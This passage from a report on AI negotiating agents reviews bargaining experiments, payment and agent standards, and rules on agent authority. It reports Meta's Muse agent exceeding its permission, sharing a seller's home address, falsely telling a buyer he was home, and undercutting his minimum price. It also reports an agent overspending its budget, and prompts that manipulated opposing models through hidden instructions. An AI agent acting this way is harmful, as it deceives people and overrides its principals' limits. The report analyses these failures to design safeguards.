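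| A fixed deadline | A random choice of final proposer | No built-in advantage for either side | Certainty about who has the last word |
| Agents with different costs | Bidding for each task | Work can go to whoever does it most cheaply | Honest bids, unless the payment rule ensures them |
| A group choice, with money | Clarke tax | Truthful voting is a dominant strategy | The tax payments |
| A buyer and a seller with private values | Trade halfway between two named prices | Voluntary trade without a subsidy | Some worthwhile trades |
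| Weak enforcement | Deposits or small installments | A limit on what cheating can gain | Speed, or the use of money tied up in deposits |
| Too many deals to compare | All-or-nothing lottery | Only three cost calculations for two agents | Protection from an unlucky toss |
| Many issues and vague preferences | Heuristics or arguments | Agents can negotiate without a full cost function | Proofs of efficiency and honesty |

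## How language-model agents behave when they negotiate

The programs in the earlier examples do exactly what their designers wrote. A company that uses a language model as its agent instead describes its goals and the rules in ordinary sentences. The model might misread a rule, miscalculate a cost, or give way too early because its training has made it agreeable. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that in some domains a designer had no reason to program a lie, but nobody can prove in the same way how a trained model will respond to an incentive, so researchers have to run experiments.

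An agent's results depend on the rules, the model, and the *prompt*, which is the text that tells the model what its principal wants. The committee chooses only the rules, so it would learn most from experiments that change the rules and keep the models and prompts the same. Most researchers so far have changed the model or the prompt instead.

### A trade that agents often miss

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested the effect of rules most directly. In their main task, two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. Agent 1 values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1. Agent 2 has the opposite values, and neither agent knows the other's. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but isn't Pareto optimal, because it gives each agent 150, while each would get 200 if agent 1 took all of A and agent 2 took all of B.

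Pairs of agents negotiated under three sets of rules. In free talk, they only had to agree on a division. In the structured version, they had to send offers, acceptances and refusals in a fixed format inside A2A messages (A2A is a standard for communication between agents). In the checked version, a program also inspected each message before delivery and sent it back if it broke a rule. For example, agents couldn't change the deadline or skip a turn.

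Another of Albayaydh and Zhao's rules bars an agent from making an offer that is worse for itself two turns in a row unless it gives a reason. This guards against a confused agent that keeps conceding. Monotonic concession guards against the opposite fault by never letting an agent take a concession back, and the two rules can clash. In the main fax example, agent 1's offers would save it 4, then 3, then 2. Albayaydh and Zhao's rule would require an explanation by the third round, although these concessions are how Zeuthen's strategy reaches the deal with the largest product.

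Their rule is also harder to enforce than monotonic concession, because the agent that receives an offer can't check whether it is worse for the sender, which depends on the sender's private values. If agent 1 asks for 20 fewer units of A and 30 more units of B, it loses 10, but an agent with the opposite values would gain 40. The checking program therefore has to know each agent's values.

The table shows results for two fairly small models, with 30 trials for each set of rules. Efficiency is the total value of a deal as a share of the maximum. The last two columns cover only the trials that counted as agreements.

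| Model | Rules | Agreements | Average efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free talk | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free talk | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

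The difference in agreement rates is smaller than it looks. Albayaydh and Zhao read the transcripts of the three talks in which Llama 3.1 had apparently failed, and found that two had ended in agreement. The scoring program missed these deals because the agent hadn't used the word "accept" in one and hadn't put it on a separate line in the other. Llama 3.1's corrected agreement rate is about 97 percent, with only one failed trial.

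Efficiency is the more serious problem. In free talk, both models averaged barely more than the 75 percent they would have reached by splitting everything evenly. The structured format helped Llama 4 Scout but barely changed Llama 3.1's average. Scout's improvement may not be due only to the format, because the free-talk agents also weren't explicitly prompted to look for mutually beneficial trades.

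Checking the messages didn't change either model's average by more than chance could explain. Albayaydh and Zhao consider the reduced variation their most robust finding because it appears in both models. Llama 3.1's standard deviation fell by almost half, but Scout's fell only from 6.6 to 5.8 points, which could easily happen by chance in 30 trials.

The checks did little for efficiency, probably because an even split breaks none of the rules. The one-step protocol might do more, since only one agent would have to notice the full trade. If one agent submitted that trade and the other submitted the even split, the trade would win because its product is 40,000, compared with 22,500 for the even split. But the protocol needs both agents' values to calculate the products, so the agents would have to declare those values first and might lie about them.

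A third task was the closest to the postmen's problem. Three agents, each with private costs, had to divide five jobs among themselves. They reached a deal in only one of 24 trials, at 52 percent efficiency. All three had to agree on the same assignment within six rounds, which may have been too hard for a small model. Albayaydh and Zhao used up their quota of model calls before they could try the other two sets of rules, and they later found that their software would have given the agents the same instructions under all three sets. The task therefore provides no evidence about the effect of the rules.

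### A truthful auction with untruthful bids

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a sealed-bid auction under the second-price rule from the telephone example. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the item went to the agent that valued it at 90 in all 30 trials. That agent bid exactly 90 every time with Scout but only once with Llama 3.1, where its other bids ranged from 75 to 100.

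Albayaydh and Zhao call this split between the models their sharpest finding, and conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of honesty does not automatically carry over into a model's behavior. They are right, but the guarantee itself still held, since Llama 3.1 gained nothing from its untruthful bids. If the other agents bid honestly, the winner pays 65 and gains 25 with any bid above 65, so bidding 75 was careless but did not reduce the gain.

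Careless bidding would reduce an agent's gains if its rivals' values were closer to its own. If another agent had valued the item at 85, Llama 3.1's bid of 75 would have lost an item on which it could have gained 5, and the allocation would also have been inefficient. Thirty auctions with the same winning value also can't show whether Scout works out the best bid or just repeats the number in its prompt.

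The result is still encouraging for a committee that expects agents of mixed quality. The second-price rule requires very little of an agent, and an imprecise bidder got the same outcome as an exact one. If the winner had paid its own bid, Llama 3.1's agent would have paid anywhere from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90 to it.

### Long lists and fast replies

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents deal with agents for restaurants or building contractors. Agents can search for businesses, send text messages, propose orders, pay, and fetch new messages. They can write whatever they like in the messages. A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating. An order that meets all of the customer's requirements is worth twice the average price of the items, and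 any other order is worth nothing. The researchers could therefore calculate the highest possible total value for all the customers.

When each agent received the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to this maximum. They did worse when they had to find the businesses themselves with a keyword search. The researchers then changed only the number of results the keyword search returned.

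Every model did worse with longer lists of results. With 100 results instead of 3, the customers' total gain fell by 4 percent for GPT-4o, by 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and by 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that compares all its options can't lose by having more of them, since it can ignore the extra ones, but most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but this didn't help it.

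This is good evidence about rules, because the model and the customers stayed the same while the market changed. It also counts against Zlotkin and Rosenschein's practice of widening the set of permitted deals, from pure deals to lotteries to multi-plan deals. They did this because a wider set can raise the largest available product but never lower it. With language-model agents, a committee may have to weigh that benefit against the chance that the agents will choose badly when they have many options. Newer models may cope better, and Bansal and colleagues think the effect comes partly from the design of their market.

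All the models also strongly favored the first proposal they received. This gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers, so businesses in such a market would gain more from investing in faster replies than in better food. The handset in the telephone example doesn't have this problem, because it collects all the bids before comparing them. A customer's agent could do the same, although a language model might then prefer whichever bid came first on its list. The rules could require that the bids be put in random order or that ordinary software compare them.

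### Bargaining against an equilibrium benchmark

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, asked whether models bargain as the theory predicts when one side has private information. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each agent also has a discount factor, which reduces its gain with every extra round, by a tenth if the factor is 0.9 and by 60 percent if it is 0.4. Both agents know both factors.

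The most efficient quantity equals average demand, because at these prices a unit is worth making if it has at least an even chance of being sold. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low, since the seller could then ask for less. Economists had already worked out the *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* for this kind of bargaining, which is a perfect equilibrium in which each agent also updates its beliefs correctly from the offers it sees. When the seller goes first, it makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts immediately and a low-demand buyer refuses. If the buyer refuses, the seller infers that demand is low, and they agree in the second round.

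Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the 2,160 main negotiations, each model bargained against a copy of itself. The prompts included all the formulas and an instruction to refuse any deal that would lose money, but not a description of the equilibrium strategy.

| | Models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
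| Average rounds to agreement | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible gain, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible gain after discounting | 66.2% | 96.4% |
| Buyer's share of the gain, when the buyer is much more patient | 70.9% | about 91% |
| Buyer's share of the gain, when the seller is much more patient | 40.2% | about 13% |

The last two rows show most clearly whether the models respond to incentives. Greater patience brought an agent a larger share, as predicted, but moving from one extreme to the other changed the buyer's share by 31 percentage points instead of the predicted 78. The models pulled every outcome toward an even split, as Albayaydh and Zhao's agents did in their trade.

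The models also didn't use the seller's clever opening offer. Sellers that went first proposed about 60 units on average, which was halfway between the two levels of demand and right for neither. Buyers sometimes bluffed about their demand. According to an automated reading of their reasoning, high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones in 14 percent of their moves in an average negotiation, while low-demand buyers imitated high-demand ones in 1 percent. In equilibrium, buyers should bluff most when they are impatient, but the models bluffed least when they were impatient.

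The table probably exaggerates the loss from delay. A round between two programs takes seconds, and the discount factors exist only in the prompts. A company whose agents need three rounds instead of one may lose almost nothing, so the 95.4 percent is probably closer to what it would see in practice. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test.

The three weakest models, one from each of three companies, made deals that lost money for at least one party in 19 percent of negotiations, despite instructions in the prompt not to. The rate was 0.6 percent for the mid-strength models and zero for the strongest. Most of the bad deals came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini made them 36 percent of the time. Usually the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's negotiation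 set excludes such deals. Liang and Xu recommend that companies using weak models check every deal automatically.

### Who talks, who goes first and who is patient

Liang and Xu also tested a change that a committee could make, which was to let the agents send only numbers. This raised GPT-5-mini buyers' share of the gain from 42 to 51 percent, but it shifted the division in the sellers' favor for two of Google's three models. Conversation therefore affects how these models divide the gain even when the numbers and the equilibrium stay the same. Banning it might remove some opportunities for manipulation, but a committee couldn't assume that the ban would affect all companies equally.

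The other change was the order of offers. Buyers received 54 percent of the gain when they went first and 53 percent when they went second, so a fair way to choose the first proposer may make little difference with these models.

Patience mattered much more, and a principal can choose how patient its agent acts, which the older theory didn't consider. How much a company really loses by waiting depends on its business, but the discount factor in its agent's prompt can be set to any value. A company that needs a deal quickly could tell its agent to act as if it could wait. In this experiment the other agent also learned the discount factor and made concessions based on it, so the figure worked like an unchecked declaration. This gives a principal a reason to misstate it, as with private worths, although Liang and Xu found that the best setting varies with the model and the side it is on.

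In one calculation, patience accounts for 90 percent of the variation in the buyer's share that four factors explain. But together the four factors explain only about 15 percent of the total variation. Much of the division depends on other things, including the choice of model.

### Unequal agents

When models bargained with copies of themselves under identical prompts, the buyer received an average of 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The rules treated both sides alike, except that only the buyer knew the demand. When Liang and Xu paired the three companies' strongest models with each other, Google's did best, receiving 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. Qwen received only 27 percent as a seller, although it was among the most efficient models when it bargained with itself. A model can therefore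 be good at finding valuable deals and still get a small share of the gain.

Between two models from the same company, the stronger one did better as both buyer and seller. A GPT-5-mini buyer received 35 percent from a GPT-5.2 seller. With the roles reversed, the GPT-5.2 buyer received 52 percent.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), unequal agents traded real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco told the company's model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell. Each received an agent with a budget of $100, and the agents traded in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. The agents had no set protocol. Software called on them in random order, and they could post an item, make an offer or close a deal in ordinary language. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

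This was one of four parallel runs, and Anthropic didn't tell the participants how the runs differed. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku. When the same item sold in more than one run, an Opus agent sold it for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent on average, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost a participant 12 or 13 percent on each deal. In one case, the same seller and buyer traded the same broken bicycle for $65 when Opus was selling and for $38 when Haiku was.

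The participants barely noticed the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opposite ratings could cancel out in these averages, but the other questions gave similar results. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the two mixed runs, 17 preferred their purchases and sales under Opus and 11 under Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance. They probably had no way to notice, since someone who sells an old bicycle for $38 doesn't normally find out what a better negotiator would have charged.

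Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the experiment is good evidence that a stronger model helps its principal. It provides much less evidence about the effect of rules, because all four runs used the same rules. The runs can't show whether a set protocol would have led to better deals or a smaller gap between stronger and weaker models. Anthropic says the experiment worked, and it did show that agents can trade without a protocol. But nobody calculated the best possible set of trades, so the 186 deals might have captured most of the possible gains or only a small part of them.

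The gap may be smaller in retail. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes simulated retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more than buyers whose agents were as good as the seller's. Retail prices may leave less room for bargaining than the price of a second-hand bicycle, but the studies also used different models.

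In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's plan, this kind of inequality hardly arises, because the committee publishes the best strategy and every company can copy it. Project Deal had no such strategy to publish, so the result depended on skill. Rules that demand less skill should narrow the gap, as the second-price auction did for Llama 3.1. None of these experiments tests this prediction directly, but a committee could test it by repeating Project Deal with the same people and models under a sealed-bid rule.

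### How much do instructions matter?

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be friendly, while others asked them to bargain hard. Anthropic found that neither approach worked noticeably better. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also started with much higher asking prices. After accounting for this, the difference was about $1 and could have been due to chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about models because participants chose their own instructions, and people who want a tough agent may differ from the others in what they own or how well they know its price.

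Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), was more controlled. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, described their taste in a short chat with Claude, and sent an agent to trade the book for one they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents represented them. Anthropic later reran each office's market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

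According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure everyone got a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, so the instructions changed what the agents did. But on a score based on Claude's own ranking of the books, the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher. Using Opus instead of Haiku raised the score by 0.12 points.

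Anthropic concludes that the model matters more than the instructions. That seems right for the kinds of instructions it compared, which set an attitude and leave the method to the model. Other kinds of prompts might make a bigger difference. In Liang and Xu's experiment, changing a discount factor in the prompt moved the buyer's share by about as much as replacing OpenAI's models with Alibaba's.

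Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, kept the model fixed and had people compete to write the best prompt. In the first version of the study, 253 entrants from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini agents, and every agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The agents negotiated the price of a chair, the terms of a lease, and a job offer. The last two involve several issues, so the agents can gain by trading concessions. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan, where several of the researchers work.

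The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt for warmth, meaning how much it told the agent to be friendly and understanding. Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often, and their opponents rated them more highly. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more points overall. MIT Sloan's press release *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* states that warm agents consistently outperform cold ones, but it omits that when a negotiation ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points from it and dominant agents claimed more. Warm agents did better overall because they reached deals more often.

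This resembles the fax agents' game of chicken, in which holding out brings either a better deal or no deal. The advantage of warmth may therefore depend on the rules. Under the one-step protocol, agents can't fail to agree in this way, so warm agents might lose their main advantage and still tend to accept less. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't vary the protocol, so they couldn't test this. Entrants also chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may have written better prompts in other respects.

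Some of the most effective prompts had the model plan its moves step by step or send messages that manipulated the opposing model into disclosing private information, tactics that the older theory doesn't cover. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents can lie about their tasks, but an offer can't change how the opponent's program works. In a negotiation between language models, the offer and the principal's instructions both reach the model as text, so the model may confuse them. Equilibrium calculations don't cover an agent whose opponent can change how it works during the negotiation. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their checking program would also miss manipulation in a correctly formatted message.

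### Preferences that the agent has to guess

The theory assumes that each agent has an explicit number for every outcome. Liang and Xu's agents came close to this, since their prompts contained the payoff formulas. The agents in Anthropic's markets, by contrast, had to work out their principals' preferences from a short conversation.

In Project Swap, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on an average of 61 percent of the pairs. That is about 27 of the 45 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing, though Anthropic considers it surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic saw this as a sign of how accurately the agent had guessed his taste, but a second one was probably worth much less to him than the first.

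Agents may also ignore a limit they know. Stanford HAI describes an agent whose principal hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent negotiated the usual price of about $1,000 down to $900 and bought the phone, $400 over budget.

A mistake of this kind affects the whole analysis, because the theory measures efficiency by the utilities that the agents use. Two agents can reach a deal that is Pareto optimal by those utilities but leaves both principals with something they don't want. Anthropic found that the agents in its book market traded well, and that the market fell short of the best possible result mainly because they didn't know enough about the people they represented. A different bargaining procedure would not have given them that information.

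## Writing rules for AI agents that deal with each other and with people

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI made its personal agents, called Dots, available to anyone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), the user confirms every payment a Dot makes through ChatGPT Wallet, which so far works only in the US. Users can also block purchases above an amount they set, according to Infobae's *Cuál es la diferencia entre los asistentes ChatGPT, IA Dots de OpenAI* (2026).

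An agent can do harm before anyone pays. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse agreed to sell his keyboard, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, replied "Yep, I'm here!" Robb knew nothing about this. He had given Muse an "always allow" permission but expected it to check with him before accepting an offer. For another item, Muse suggested that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that this was an error.

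Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theory doesn't cover most of these failures because it assumes that an agent obeys its principal and that both sides know what they are dealing with. A committee writing rules for today's agents has to cover cases where these assumptions fail, as well as the bargaining itself.

### What the current standards settle

Suppose a buyer's agent is looking for a hotel room. The buyer would pay up to $1,000, and the hotel would accept $910 or more. Several published standards could apply to the booking.

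The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as the buyer's calendar or the hotel's list of free rooms. Its November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires users to consent explicitly to data access, although the companion document *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) makes the authorization procedure optional. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes how the July 2026 revision deals with trust between the systems that handle a user's request. These rules all concern access, so they don't prevent an agent from overpaying for the room.

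Agent2Agent (A2A) carries the messages between the buyer's agent and the hotel's. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the standard, A2A defines a card that describes each agent, a task with a state and a history, messages, and the task's outputs. Version 0.2.1 lists negotiation among the standard's goals, but the agents negotiate only over whether to exchange text, files or structured data. The hotel's agent could ask for $1,500, then $900, then $1,200, and every message would be valid under A2A.

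The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed with more than 60 other companies, adds *mandates*, which record what a principal has authorized an agent to do and within what limits. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the buyer's agent needs a checkout mandate, which proves to the merchant that it may buy the items, and a payment mandate, which proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. (IBM describes the first version, which used the terms "intent" and "cart" mandates.) A user who is present approves the final purchase. Otherwise, the user signs constraints in advance, and the agent later signs for a purchase that fits them. Ordinary software must show the user what they are signing and check the purchase, because AP2's designers treat the agent itself as a potential attacker.

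AP2 comes closest to constraining the bargain, but it sets only an outer limit. If a mandate caps the price at $1,000, an agent that pays $999 passes every check, and so does one that pays $911. The mandates also cover only the buyer's side. Robb was selling, so AP2 would not have protected his minimum price.

The Paypers reports that the American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) to give agents' transactions verifiable terms, a governing law and a route to recourse. At Level 1, the lowest level, the hotel publishes its terms at a known web address, and an agent that finds them and goes ahead has consented. Higher levels add a signed acceptance and then a chosen court or arbitrator. Level 1 gives the buyer a take-it-or-leave-it offer on everything except the price, so an agent could negotiate a good rate and lose the benefit through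 a clause that forbids refunds.

None of these standards determines who makes the first offer, whether an agent may withdraw a concession, or how the two sides divide the $90 between their limits. Albayaydh and Zhao made this criticism of MCP and A2A, and it also applies to the other two. The standards were written for other purposes, so the omission isn't a fault, but a committee that adopts all four has not yet chosen any rules of encounter.

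### Auditing an arbiter

In *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), the technology company Cognizant describes a system it built to set prices in a marketplace of language-model agents. The agents look for rooms and talk to each other, but they can't agree on a binding price. The buyer's side creates a mandate with a private ceiling, and ordinary code on the seller's side submits a sealed bid containing the seller's floor. A program called the arbiter then sets the price halfway between the floor and either the ceiling or the catalogue price, whichever is lower. If the floor is too high, there is no deal. The buyer has to approve the offer before any money moves.

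For two sides that care only about money, Nash's solution is the price halfway between the floor and the ceiling. With a floor of $910, a ceiling of $1,000 and a catalogue price of $1,050, the price is $955 and each side gains $45. The table shows what happens if the two sides declare other figures.

| Buyer declares | Hotel declares | Price | Buyer's real gain | Hotel's real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
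| $1,000 | $910 | $955 | $45 | $45 |
| $920 | $910 | $915 | $85 | $5 |
| $1,000 | $990 | $995 | $5 | $85 |
| $920 | $990 | No deal | $0 | $0 |

If the hotel is honest, the buyer gains $40 by declaring $920, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Cognizant acknowledges that the rule doesn't guarantee truthful bids. It bars the agents from filling in the figures themselves, so that an overly agreeable model can't give money away. This is a sensible precaution against bad models, but it doesn't change the incentive to lie. The designers Zlotkin and Rosenschein worried about, here the person who types in the ceiling and the company that programs the floor, can still lie.

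The damage depends on what each side knows about the other. Suppose each true figure is equally likely to be any amount between $800 and $1,100. The arbiter then works like the earlier sale of computing time, where the two sides traded at the midpoint of their named prices. In one equilibrium, a hotel with a floor of $910 declares about $948 and a buyer with a ceiling of $1,000 declares about $958, so they trade at $953, close to the $955 that honest declarations would give. But if the hotel's floor is $940, it declares about $968, which is more than the buyer's $958, so there is no deal and the two sides lose a gain of $60.

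Few buyers will work this out. A hotel that sells thousands of rooms can try different figures until it finds the most profitable one, while a family that books once a year will probably enter its real budget. If the hotel declares $950 and the family declares $1,000, the hotel gains $65 and the family $25. In Project Deal, the other side's stronger model cost some participants money. The arbiter removes that advantage, but not the advantage of experience.

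The arbiter also lets the buyer work out the hotel's floor, though it never shows it. A buyer who declared $1,000 and got an offer of $955 can calculate that the floor was 2 × 955 − 1,000 = $910. Since the buyer still has to approve the offer, it could refuse, start again with a ceiling of $910 and save $45. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a later version in which the arbiter restricts repeated negotiations for identical bookings, but a buyer might get around this by adding a night or using a second account. Holding buyers to any price below their declared ceiling would be more reliable, but they would lose the right to change their minds.

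An agent could reveal its user's price ceiling even before the arbiter is involved. If the user asks it for a trip under $1,000, the agent may repeat that limit while asking hotels about rooms, and a hotel could then program its bidding code to declare $990.

The hotel can manipulate even the catalogue price, because the hotel sets it. The catalogue price protects a rich or careless buyer, since someone with a ceiling of $1,200 pays $980, halfway between $910 and the catalogue price of $1,050. If the hotel raised the catalogue price to $1,200, the same buyer would pay $1,055.

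### Three sellers instead of one

Competition between sellers allows a better rule. Suppose three hotels offer equivalent rooms and have floors of $910, $940 and $980. Under the halfway rule, a buyer with a ceiling of $1,000 gets offers of $955, $970 and $990, and takes the $955 offer. The cheapest hotel has a reason to exaggerate its floor. If it declares a floor of $938, its offer is $969, which still wins, and it gains $59 instead of $45.

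Under the second-price rule from the telephone auction, the cheapest hotel would get $940 and gain $30, and no hotel would have a reason to misstate its floor.

The buyer may still have a motive to lie. If the arbiter never charges more than the buyer's declared ceiling, a buyer who declares $920 excludes the two more expensive hotels and pays $920 instead of $940. The committee could remove this motive too by using the ceiling only to decide whether the purchase goes ahead, not to set the price. The buyer would pay $940 if they declared at least that much, and otherwise there would be no deal. Honesty would then be a dominant strategy for everyone. The drawback is that a buyer whose true ceiling is $930 would get no room, even though the cheapest hotel would have accepted $920. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that losses of this kind are unavoidable in two-party trade.

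The rooms have to be equivalent, because a single ceiling can't express a preference between them. A buyer who would pay $50 more for the second hotel's location gains more from that hotel than from the cheapest one. The hotels also have to be rivals. If the second hotel colluded with the winner by declaring $980, the winner would get $980 and the two could share the extra $40.

### How much authority to give an agent

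In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* relays the story, citing two people familiar with the company's thinking who said it wanted to learn how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic is working on "negotiating norms", including how often an agent should ask its user for guidance and how it should judge other AI systems without becoming ever more suspicious. One idea is to give agents digitally signed documents containing the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

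Signed limits would have helped Robb only if ordinary software had enforced them. IT之家's *Meta AI 智能体 Muse 被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易*, a Chinese account of the Guardian's reporting, adds that Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address and then asked friends to test it. Muse still gave them the address, and five people ended up with it. A program that checks each offer against a minimum price will enforce that limit even though a language model may fail to follow the same instruction in its prompt.

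The committee also has to decide who may see the limits. An agent that shows its signed mandate to the other side proves that it is authorized, but it can also use the limit as a threat. Suppose a room is worth $1,000 to a buyer, who signs a mandate with a ceiling of $920. The hotel can see that the agent can't go higher, and it does better to accept than to lose the sale. But if the hotel's agent shows a signed floor of $990, they have no deal, as in the fax agents' game of chicken. The threat is also weaker than it looks, since under AP2 an agent may present another open mandate after a rejection. It seems better to show the limits only to whoever checks the purchase.

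AP2 partly does this, because agents may disclose only the constraints that the check requires. A spending limit could go to the payment company without going to the hotel. But AP2 lets one company play several roles. A travel site that sold rooms and ran the customer's wallet might learn what the customer would have paid, and could use that information next time.

When an agent should return to the principal depends partly on cost. If an interruption costs the principal $2 worth of attention, and the agent makes a $30 mistake in one purchase out of 20, asking every time costs more than the $1.50 it saves. For purchases ten times as large, asking is clearly worth it. Asking too often may also make people careless, since somebody who has approved 30 harmless messages is likely to choose "always allow". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), OpenAI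 now describes its Dots as less likely to ask again for permission the user has already given. That is convenient, but Muse's mistake was to assume a permission that Robb thought he hadn't given. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* attributes the mistake to the difference between permission for a task and approval of each action.

When the principal gives approval also affects the bargaining. If the principal approves the limits beforehand, the agent can close the deal itself. A principal who approves only the final price can see the best offer and still walk away, while the hotel holds the room. An agent could abuse this by agreeing to $955 and then reporting that its principal insists on $935. The committee could allow the principal only a yes or no, within a fixed time.

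### What an agent may withhold or claim

An agent that had to answer every question truthfully would be a poor negotiator, because a hotel could ask it for the most it would pay. A workable norm would let agents keep quiet about their limits, deadlines and other options, but forbid them to state anything false about the world. Muse broke this norm when it told the buyer that Robb was at home, and again an hour later when it apologized, claiming Robb had been "tied up" (Bot Mutiny, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address*, 2026).

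False statements about an agent's own negotiating limits are a harder case. American lawyers' professional rules forbid false statements of material fact, but ordinarily don't treat a claim about what a client would accept as one. A lawyer may say that a client won't pay more than $920 when the client would pay $1,000. AI agents should arguably be held to a stricter rule, because a company can build it into every copy at once and a model that habitually bluffs about prices may bluff about other things.

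However, a norm against false statements wouldn't solve the arbiter's problem. Most people wouldn't call a buyer's low bid of $920 a lie. A company whose agents always bid their true ceilings would lose money to companies whose agents don't, just as the honest family lost money to the hotel. Anthropic can decide alone that its agents will not invent a rival offer, but it can't expect its customers to accept truthful bidding unless the price rule makes it profitable.

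Binding offers should be separate from conversation. The agents could discuss the room in ordinary language, but only a signed message with the price, dates and terms would count as an offer. The hotel in an AP2 purchase already has to sign the final checkout. Albayaydh and Zhao also mention work on training models to trade, in which separating offers from free text made it much easier to calculate what a deal was worth. The separation also limits the harm from manipulation, because a hidden instruction might still make an agent reveal its ceiling but could not make it pay more.

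What counts as binding matters because the law already recognizes deals between programs. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person has reviewed it. Anthropic's statement that legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet" is therefore too strong, though it is fair on the question of who pays when a model ignores its user. Clubic explains that under French law an agent can act only within its mandate, but those rules are about human agents.

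### Records, penalties and recourse

In a dispute, AP2's mandates and receipts show what the user authorized and what the merchant sold, but not how the agents arrived at the price. If the hotel's agent falsely claimed that another customer had just offered $990, the evidence is in the conversation, and the two sides may have kept different parts of it. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* warns that across millions of transactions a day, the record may be partial, inconsistent or missing. The committee could require both agents to keep every message, or have a third party store a fingerprint of the conversation so that neither side can alter it later without detection.

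Records let auditors check some private facts. If an agent said its limit was $920 but its signed mandate set a ceiling of $1,000, an auditor can tell that it lied. Principals who expect audits might sign lower ceilings and raise them later, so the auditor should look at the whole series of mandates.

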